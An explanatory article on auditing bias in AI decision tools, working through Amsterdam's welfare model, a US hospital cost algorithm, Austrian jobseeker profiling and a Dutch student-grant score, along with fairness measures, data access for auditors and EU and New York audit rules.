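# Auditing the data behind deployed AI tools and monitoring how use changes them

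## How bias enters an AI tool and how use can change it

An audit of an AI tool is a systematic examination of the tool, the data behind it and its effects, usually against criteria fixed in advance. Public bodies and companies use AI tools to score welfare applications, rank job candidates, summarise case files and advise doctors. Most of these tools use machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in its training data (past cases, texts or images) and applies them to new data. Each past case often has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The organisation that builds or supplies the tool is the provider, and the one that uses it is the deployer. An auditor may work for either, as staff or under contract, or come from outside both, as regulators and journalists do.

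In this field, bias is a systematic distortion that puts a group of people at a disadvantage. Discrimination is a legal matter and depends on protected attributes, the characteristics that discrimination law covers. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) lists those in the UK's Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, race, religion and sex. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes one of the most prominent failures. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning system to detect errors and fraud in childcare benefit applications. The system used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums.

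Some laws now require audits. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an automated hiring tool must have an independent bias audit before its first use and every year afterwards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) surveys this and other rules.

### From a goal to a decision

Amsterdam built a model to flag welfare applications for closer review, and gave journalists its code and documentation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the newsroom's own tests of the model in enough detail to follow a single prediction from start to finish.

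The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. A model cannot predict a policy goal, so the city needed a target that exists in records and chose "investigation worthiness". Choosing a target takes judgement, and that judgement can favour one group before anyone collects data. Deman gives the example of an employer who wants to predict who will be a good employee. If the employer measures this by how long people stay rather than by what they produce, the model will give lower scores to groups that changed jobs more often in the past.

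Amsterdam then took data from its own past investigations and described each application by 15 features, none of which stated the applicant's sex or ethnic background. Leaving those out gives people limited protection, because a postcode can reveal ethnic origin and a career gap can reveal sex. Each of these is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts biases into seven types by the stage at which they arise, and two are relevant here. Historical bias is present even when every record is correct and no group is missing, because the records describe an unequal past. Representation bias arises when the data contain too few cases from some part of the population on which the tool will be used. This can happen because developers gathered cases in another city or decade, because a group is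 small however carefully they sample, or because the sampling reaches some people more easily than others. About 45% of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, which many developers have used to train image classifiers, came from the United States, and 1% came from China. Amsterdam's data also had a mismatch, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers working without the model had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

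Measurement bias most often enters through the label. It arises when a proxy reflects the real quantity poorly, or reflects it differently for different groups. Suresh and Guttag describe a company that counts errors at several factories but watches one more closely. That factory will show more errors even if its workers make no more errors than workers at the other factories. The city of Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that caseworkers were quicker to mark a non-Dutch applicant's file as worth investigating.

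These biases need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, and he also collects more data on women. His model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the additional ratings contain the same prejudice.

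Two further biases come from how the model is built. Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, a general language tool may classify local song lyrics in young Chicagoans' posts as threats. Learning bias comes from the choice of what to optimise. For instance, when developers shrink a model to save computing power, it can lose accuracy mainly on rarer cases.

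Evaluation bias enters when developers test the model on data that do not resemble the people it will serve, or report only its average performance. In two common benchmarks for face analysis, 7.4% and 4.4% of the images showed dark-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on such faces and still score well.

Amsterdam's finished model scored each application, and those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. People choose this threshold. A lower one catches more faulty applications but also flags more sound ones. Fairness guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), ties the choice to how serious each kind of error is, which the applicant and the office handling the application may well judge differently.

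In the last step, a person decides how to act on the tool's output. In Amsterdam, a flag alone did not reject an applicant, and an investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Deployment bias is the gap between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. For example, courts have used scores meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. People may also trust a score too much, which is known as automation bias. Deman cites a study of 30 physicians in which wrong automated diagnoses cut the doctors' accuracy from about 86% to 27% in the worse-affected group. Human review therefore does not guarantee that someone will catch earlier errors.

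### Counting right and wrong flags

Each application has one of four possible results, and every common error measure is a fraction calculated from their counts. The figures below are for Amsterdam's original model and are derived from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published. "Worth investigating" means the application had that label.

| Out of 100 applications from each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
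|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating (true positive) | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating (false positive) | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating (false negative) | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating (true negative) | 39.3 | 22.6 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the tool flags, whether or not the flags are correct. It is 34.6% for Dutch applicants and 53.0% for non-Dutch applicants. The *disparate impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. With Dutch applicants as the reference, it is 53.0 / 34.6, or about 1.53. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025) treats values between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. A low ratio hurts the group if the tool selects people for a benefit, such as a job interview, while a high ratio hurts it if the tool selects people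 for a burden, such as an investigation.

Three other measures have the same numerator, the false positives, and differ only in what they divide it by.

- The *false positive rate* divides by everyone who should not be flagged. An applicant whose papers are in order would want to know this one. It was 25.9% for Dutch applicants and 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants.
- The *false discovery rate* divides by everyone the tool flagged, and so gives the chance that a given flag is wrong. It was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants.
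- The *false positive share* divides by the whole group: 13.7% against 17.7%.

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate and against non-Dutch applicants by the other measures. These results were calculated correctly. The labels marked 47 in 100 Dutch applications and 60 in 100 non-Dutch ones as worth investigating, and when such rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise all the measures at once. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it held that investigating people without cause harms them and that the groups should bear that harm evenly. The choice is defensible, but it leaves open whether the difference in rates reflects the applicants themselves or how caseworkers labelled them.

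### An invented benefits office

An invented example removes that doubt because its true figures are known. A benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The true error rate is 10% in both groups, so 800 applications from A and 200 from B contain errors. Caseworkers have investigated 800 applications from A and 400 from B, chosen at random within each group, and found errors in 80 from A and 40 from B.

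| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applications with errors, in truth | 800 | 200 |
| Investigated | 800 | 400 |
| Errors found | 80 | 40 |

The office investigated one in ten applications from group A and one in five from group B. Among the investigated cases, the error rate is 10% in both groups, which matches the true rate. The other 8,800 applications have no label because no caseworker investigated them (the problem of selective labels), and 880 of them contain undetected errors. The office now wants a tool trained on these records to choose which applications to investigate. If that tool flags B more often than A, a higher error rate in B cannot explain the gap.

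### What the data can reveal and what the outputs can

Suppose the finished tool does flag B more often. An auditor with black-box access, who can submit applications and read the results but see nothing else, can measure the gap. To find out that caseworkers had investigated B at twice the rate of A, she needs the office's records. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developers' own test results, because it lets an auditor trace a fault back to a dataset or a design decision. They also warn that test data can share the training data's bias and so hide it, and that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

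The unequal rates of investigation in the records do not prove that this tool treats B worse, because the developers may have corrected for them or set the threshold so that they hardly matter. Cen and Alur's main argument for output tests is that querying a system gives an auditor evidence about that system, whereas evidence from its code or data is less conclusive. Auditors can also run such a test before release, on hypothetical applicants, and it stays valid when the developers change how they train the model. It cannot show whether the developers followed good practice or what they intended.

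The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and accept that many audits need more. Neither form of access by itself gives an auditor the correct outcome for each case. An auditor can calculate selection rates and disparate impact ratios from queries alone, but a false positive rate requires knowing which applications were in order, which again depends on the labels. Even with individual records, the comparison can fail. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage, and found that stripping down or anonymising the individual records could strongly increase the error in simple comparisons between groups.

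### After release

A tool that passes every test at release can still go wrong later because the world or the tool has changed. Providers train many tools only once, so the same application would receive the same score five years later. They retrain others, on a schedule or continuously, and the same application may then receive a different score next month.

The usual problem with a fixed tool is drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between the inputs and the truth. At the benefits office, more self-employed people might start to apply, which changes the inputs. A new rule on housing costs might also turn a correct way of filling in the form into an error, so the inputs could look the same as before but mean something different. Retraining on recent cases can correct for drift if the recent labels are sound.

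In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum named the resulting harm emergent bias. This bias appears only once a system is in use, either because the population, its knowledge or its values have changed since the design, or because the users are not the ones the designers had in mind. The ICO uses the term in much the same way, but Deman uses it for bias that arises when several AI systems interact, so a reader of audit reports has to check which sense the auditor means.

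The bias in Amsterdam's model for flagging applicants changed between testing and live use, and nobody has fully explained why. After the first tests, the city adjusted the training data, and on applications from 2021 and 2022 the new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Before the live pilot, the city stated in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, from June to August 2023, the model wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. This fits the Amsterdam case but is too strong for a simple gap in selection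 rates, which a test on hypothetical applicants can reveal before release.

Drift can happen without the tool causing it, but in a feedback loop the tool's own outputs affect the data it later receives or learns from. This happens most obviously through retraining. If the benefits office investigates only the cases the tool flags, and then retrains the tool on those investigations, each version learns from cases that the previous version picked. The closely watched factory is also in a feedback loop once managers respond to its higher error count by watching it even more closely.

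A tool can create a feedback loop even if its model never changes. If the office's tool counts earlier investigations as a sign of risk, each flag adds an investigation to someone's file and raises that person's score the next year, even if the caseworker found nothing wrong.

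## Examining the plan: what the tool predicts and what it assumes

Some of the faults an audit looks for are already in the plan before anyone collects data. For example, Amsterdam chose "investigation worthiness" as its target, which made caseworkers' judgement part of the model. An auditor can therefore begin by reading the plan and writing an assumptions register, a table of the choices behind the tool, who made each one, and what evidence would prove it wrong.

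The auditor writes the register before she opens the data, because once the results are known, she or the people who bought the tool could easily settle on a standard that it happens to meet. She works from the contract, the supplier's specification, policy papers and interviews. The register needs to include the stated goal, the quantity the tool predicts, the action a score triggers, and the alternatives the organisation rejected, including having no tool at all. The register for the invented benefits office might look like this.

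| Entry | The office's choice | Who chose it | Evidence that would refute the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lose less money to errors in applications | The director | Most errors involve trivial sums, or leave the applicant underpaid |
| Quantity predicted | Whether a caseworker would record an error | The supplier | Caseworkers who reread the same files disagree about which contain errors |
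| Action | A high score sends the application to an investigator | The head of investigations | Investigations rarely change a payment, or people with sound claims withdraw them |
| Alternatives rejected | Picking applications at random; a clearer form; no tool | The director and the supplier | The tool finds no more errors than random picks do, or a clearer form prevents more |

The auditor can use the office's records to set a number for the last row, since 1,200 random investigations found 120 errors. If the tool also picks 1,200 cases, it has to find clearly more than 120 errors. Chance alone could move the count from random picks by about 20 either way (twice the square root of 1,200 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the auditor might ask for more than 140. A tool could pass that test and still miss the goal if the additional errors it finds involve trivial sums.

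Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) offer a model for this kind of document in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences, where it means that a measurement captures what it is supposed to, and use it to ask whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that auditors should also ask why the institution chose AI and what would happen without it. They add that a public body buying a tool should secure access to documentation, change logs and incident reports, and should know whether it can drop the tool without losing its data.

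### Health cost in place of health need

The choice of what to predict can matter more than any later step. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

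The programme was meant to help people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted the total cost of each patient's care over the coming year. Patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th. This plan made two large assumptions: that cost tracks illness, and that the patients with the greatest needs gain most from the programme. The manufacturer had reasons for choosing cost. Insurance claims record it well, the programmes exist partly to save money, and most of the industry did the same.

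The researchers obtained the tool's inputs, scores and target, along with later medical records, for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. They compared how much care cost and how ill patients were for Black and White patients with the same score.

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This is possible because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several causes, including trouble with transport or time off work, discrimination by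 doctors, and distrust of the health system. The tool did not use race as an input, but because it predicted cost accurately, its scores reflected the gap in spending. An audit that checked only how accurately the tool predicted cost would have passed it.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model put at or above the 97th percentile.

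| Label | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the tool selected. That group then accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, which is a reasonable trade-off for a programme that aims to help the sick.

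The much larger rise that also circulates, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that involved no new label. Using the original tool's scores, the researchers swapped White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, and the study's abstract is easy to misread that way. But the simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows when the tool makes its prediction. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5%, so that figure is too much to promise a hospital from a better label.

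The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined cost with health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A better label fixes only the assumption that cost reflects how sick a patient is. The plan also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, which none of these experiments tests.

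### Austria's classification of jobseekers

The same assumption about who gains from help failed in Austria, and an auditor could have spotted the problem in the design documents. The country's public employment service built a system to sort jobseekers by whether their prospects of finding work were high, medium or low. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020) analysed the system through its technical and policy documents.

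The stated goals were to make counselling more efficient and employment programmes more effective. The system predicted each person's "Integration Chance", a score it calculated when they registered, using their work history and personal characteristics. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, the designers defined re-employment in two ways. They also built separate versions of the model for people whose data might be incomplete, such as immigrants, and people with fragmented work histories, such as young adults. A register should record each of these choices, because a different definition of re-employment could put the same person in a different group.

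The employment service proposed to move resources from people with low prospects to people with medium prospects, because it expected the resources to do more good there. The score cannot support that expectation. However accurately it predicts who will find work, it does not predict how much a course would change each person's chances. For example, a course might raise one jobseeker's chance of finding work from 10% to 25%, and another's from 50% to 55%. The person with lower prospects would gain 15 points and the other only 5.

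So the register would list the assumption that programmes help people with medium prospects more than those with low prospects, and note that comparing the programmes' effects in the two groups could disprove it. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a later evaluation from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, made that comparison. It found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects, and concluded that moving the money would not bring the expected gains. A related paper from the institute, *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, found that employment programmes helped jobseekers with low prospects more than those with medium prospects, and that training programmes were not consistently less effective for them. The policy could therefore have taken help away from the people who gained most from it.

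Reading the documentation can reveal this assumption, but only data on what happened to jobseekers could refute it. Soon after the system's release, critics complained that it treated people unequally by gender and citizenship. Similarly, an auditor can see from the documentation that the score uses personal characteristics, but needs real cases to measure how many people end up in a different group as a result.

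### Auditing a tool whose goal is already fixed

The Austrian system could have passed a thorough accuracy test and still sent help to the wrong people. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue from cases like this that an audit that begins after an institution has fixed the objective may certify an unequal policy and give it impressive technical documentation. They call the result "bias laundering", and it can happen without the auditors intending it. A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, the tool scores well against that target, and the choice is presented to the public with an audit's authority.

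As a remedy, Ragnedda and Ruiu propose asking who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. The question about errors covers burdens that an accuracy test doesn't measure. For example, a tool may save an office money while applicants spend weeks gathering documents and appealing. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, and they want affected communities to influence the tool's objective before release.

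*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) takes a harder line. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and other documents, found 47 such systems in use and checked the eight most consequential against seven objections from earlier research. One objection is that being able to predict an outcome doesn't mean knowing how to change it. They argue that the flaws recur across applications, are hard to fix technically and undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that suppliers promise. They conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default, unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws.

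One reply is that people also make bad decisions, so a tool should be compared with existing practice. The hospital study gives this some support. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the tool's bias. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that a better label would correct far more of the bias than the doctors did.

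However, the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with no tool, because they were working with the flawed scores. It also counts only who entered the programme, and establishing whose health improved takes a trial.

The reply works best when people agree on the goal and disagree only about how to reach it. Better prediction does little to settle a dispute about the goal itself. A model may well be better than a caseworker at identifying jobseekers with medium prospects, but moving help to them would still be a poor policy. Even someone who accepts the reply has a reason to support the default that Wang and colleagues propose, because it requires the developer to compare the tool with existing practice. Without that comparison, anyone making the reply can only hope that the tool will do better.

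### What the law makes an audit cover

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the benefits office's tool would probably qualify as high-risk. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 10, on data, requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which is one part of an assumptions register. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find.

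Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must design them to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty does not cover the whole problem, since a model that stops learning after release can also create a feedback loop. Article 10 partly fills the gap, because under it bias needs particular attention where outputs influence future inputs.

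Under Article 72, providers must monitor a system's performance throughout its life, using data from deployers and other sources.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed when Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act take effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's full text. The two articles will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is only temporary, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

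The date for Article 72 is less clear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72 is in a later chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them have been postponed. In practice the duty will probably start when those rules do. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for providers.

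Testing a tool for ethnic bias requires data on applicants' ethnic origin, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amended Act moves the exception for this purpose from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which already applies. The exception covers "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Providers of high-risk systems may use these data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access and re-use, record their reasons, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

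The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union has extended it, under the same conditions, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. They may now look for bias in this way, but Article 4a does not require them to. One condition could cause trouble for outside auditors because it forbids the holder to pass the data to other parties or give them access to it.

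The Act also doesn't generally require an outside audit. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an independent body, and providers of other systems do their own assessments. Deployers such as public bodies must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but this duty is postponed too. This assessment comes closest to examining the goal because it covers the context of use and the people affected. However, Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate".

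New York City's Local Law 144 does require an independent auditor but gives them a much smaller task. The auditor compares how often a hiring or promotion tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them, and reports the results as impact ratios. Cen and Alur note that the rules call for historical data from the tool's use but let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor does not have to check whether the target makes sense, whether the labels are sound or whether the tool affects its own future data. The audit also does not cover age or disability.

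The hospital tool is a good test of that arithmetic, although the law would not apply to it. Black patients made up 11.9% of the study's sample and 17.7% of the patients the tool selected automatically, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for White patients. An auditor who calculated only this ratio would conclude that the tool favoured Black patients, when it was passing over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

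Coverage is another weak point of the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Whether a tool meets that test depends on how the employer uses it, which outsiders can rarely see.

Enforcement has been poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency responsible for the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook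 or consulted the city's technology office. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they have little effect if violations go undetected.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. In its November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

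## Getting access to the data, or working without it

Once the auditor has written the register, she needs evidence to check it against, and the organisation under audit usually decides how much she gets. There are roughly four levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished tool | Whether the output changes when one detail of an application changes | How often the tool flags real applicants from each group, and how often it is right |
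| Aggregate results computed by the owner | Selection rates and error rates for the groups in the owner's tables | Why the rates differ, and whether the owner counted correctly |
| Row-level data in a secure setting | The same rates for any subgroup, their margins of error, and which values are missing | Which of the developers' choices led to a gap |
| Full code and data | Which step in development caused a gap, and what another label or threshold would change | The right answer for cases nobody examined, and how staff use the scores |

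Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues show how much worse an audit gets when the owner provides less than the auditor needs. They used reoffending data on 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia and health coverage data on 221,702 people in New York State. They set aside 30% of each dataset as audit data and measured the gap between racial groups, then degraded the audit data in several ways and measured the gap again.

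Aggregates remained reliable even with random noise added to protect privacy. The method tested, differential privacy, adds enough noise that nobody can tell from the totals whether a particular person is in the data. A smaller value of the setting ε (epsilon) means more noise. With more than 5,000 people, results were still reliable at an ε of 0.05, but with 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5. The noise shifts each count by about 1/ε on average. At the benefits office, an ε of 0.5 would shift the count of 40 errors in group B by about 2, and an ε of 0.05 would shift it by about 20.

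Aggregate data can be enough to prove a case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables of right and wrong flags for the childcare benefit system, and the Institute's comparison of men and women served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Amsterdam also gave journalists aggregate results. But an auditor who has only aggregates has to trust the system owner's arithmetic and choice of cases, and can't examine a group the owner left out of the tables.

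Row-level data let her do her own counting, but only if she has enough records. In one of the simulations, the true gap was 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap in the opposite direction. The benefits office would have the same problem with a sample of 1,000 applications, which would contain about 800 from group A and 200 from group B. If a tool flagged 10% of each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points either way (twice the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × (1/800 + 1/200)). With all 10,000 applications, that margin falls to about 1.5 points.

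Missing columns cause errors when the auditor has to run the tool herself. The health coverage model used 19 features, and the audit became unreliable once two or three of the least important were missing. Missing values in just one group's records also make the audit less reliable. When 1% of the values for the disadvantaged group were missing, only 72% of the estimates stayed within the range obtained from complete data.

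Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the real ones, did worst. It understated every gap between groups in the real data, and the data from one generator indicated equal treatment whether or not it existed. The AI Act allows providers to use sensitive data only if synthetic data would be inadequate, and these results help a provider show that it would be.

If an auditor has records but no scores and cannot query the tool, she can try to rebuild the model from a description of it, as the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did in 2023 with a family allowance fund's fraud model. In the simulations, rebuilding the model worked when the description was accurate, but the reoffending audit needed about 160% more data to be nearly as reliable.

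The simulations did not cover full access to code and data. The main advantage of full access is that the auditor can change something and see what happens. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare three labels for the hospital tool because they had its inputs and target as well as its scores.

### Records to request

Whatever the level of access, the auditor should ask for the records that explain the data. Zaccour and colleagues suggest starting with datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin and contents, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. They also note that few developers write them, so she may have to assemble the same information from several sources:

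- Dataset documentation should say where each column came from and what its codes mean. If the owner removed or blurred anything to protect privacy, she needs to know that too.
- Collection dates show which rules applied to each case.
- Exclusion rules show who dropped out before training. If the benefits office deleted withdrawn applications, its data would omit people who gave up during an investigation.
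- Label instructions tell her what caseworkers had to count as an error, and when that changed.
- Model versions, with their dates and thresholds, let her match each score to the model that produced it.
- Decision logs record what staff did with each score and why they examined a case. At the benefits office, the log would show that caseworkers picked cases at random within each group, but picked twice as large a share of group B.

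### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

When the records leave out ethnic origin, an auditor cannot measure how differently a tool treats ethnic groups. Van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that the auditor also needs data on ethnic origin to tell whether a postcode acts as a proxy for it.

The most direct remedy is to ask people for their data, either when they apply or through a campaign for volunteers. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, and someone who fears an investigation has good reason not to answer. Van Bekkum also notes that organisations often cannot obtain legally valid consent. The AI Act's exception for bias testing, described in the previous section, offers another legal route.

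Official statistics can stand in for missing data if they describe the right people. Public figures on ethnic origin by postcode cover all residents, who may be quite different from those who claim a particular benefit. A statistics office can solve this by matching the list of claimants to its own registers and returning only totals.

Auditors can also infer the attribute from names and addresses, but this introduces errors. Suppose the auditor at the benefits office guesses each applicant's group and is right 90% of the time for both groups. Her "group B" then contains 1,800 people from B and 800 from A. Caseworkers actually investigated 20% of B and 10% of A, a ratio of 2, but in her data the rates are 16.9% and 10.3%, a ratio of about 1.65. Random mistakes like these hide part of the gap. Other mistakes can exaggerate it, for instance if she guesses from the postcode and caseworkers also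 chose cases by postcode.

The last option is to search for badly treated groups without naming any in advance. A computer sorts people with similar characteristics into clusters, and the auditor looks for clusters that the tool treats unusually harshly.

### The Dutch student-grant score

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on a score that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used from 2012 to 2023. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and DUO scored more than 350,000 students to find those who falsely claimed to.

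DUO calculated the score without machine learning. It gave each student points for age and distance from the parents' home, sometimes added points for mismatches in the registered age, and multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. A 21-year-old living 3 km from her parents got 65 points before that factor was applied. The factor was 1.2 at the lowest vocational level, which raised her score to 78, and 0.8 at university, which lowered it to 52. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, so she was more likely to face an investigation as a vocational student than as a university student.

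The researchers had data on 298,882 grant recipients from 2014 and 2019. They analysed the two years separately because after 2015 the grant was open only to new students in vocational education. Their method for 2014 had five steps.

1. They chose what to compare, which was the share of students rated high risk. They could not compare error rates, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students.
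2. They removed 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, for example because the distance to their parents was missing. That left 214,599. With the students left after the same step for 2019, the audit covered just over 250,000.
3. They put 20% of the students aside for testing.
4. They ran the clustering on the other 80%. It starts with everyone in one cluster, finds the cluster in which the ratings vary most, and splits it in two by education, age and distance. It repeats this until any further split would make a cluster too small.
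5. They assigned the students they had put aside to the nearest cluster and tested whether each cluster's high-risk share differed from everyone else's.

Step 3 matters because the method searches for differences between clusters and will find some even in noise. In simulations with no bias, the clusters still differed on the data used to form them, but the differences vanished on fresh data. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of clusters tested grows.

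To check the result, they used totals from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Year and cluster | Typical students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, first | University, far from parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2014, second | Higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
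| 2014, third | Vocational, close to parents | 50% | 41% |
| 2019, first | Higher professional education, over 21 | 17% | 14% |
| 2019, second | Vocational, younger, close to parents | 46% | 36% |

The clusters with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, although the clustering used no data on origin. This matched an earlier audit. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

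The match is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because DUO calculated the score almost entirely from education, age and distance, and the clustering sorted students by those same three characteristics. The clusters were therefore almost bound to have different scores. The important finding was the link to migration background, which depended on totals from Statistics Netherlands. Without those totals, an auditor would have learned that the score disadvantaged vocational students who lived near their parents, but would have needed someone who knew those students' backgrounds to find the link. The method could also miss a disadvantaged group whose members are spread evenly across the clusters.

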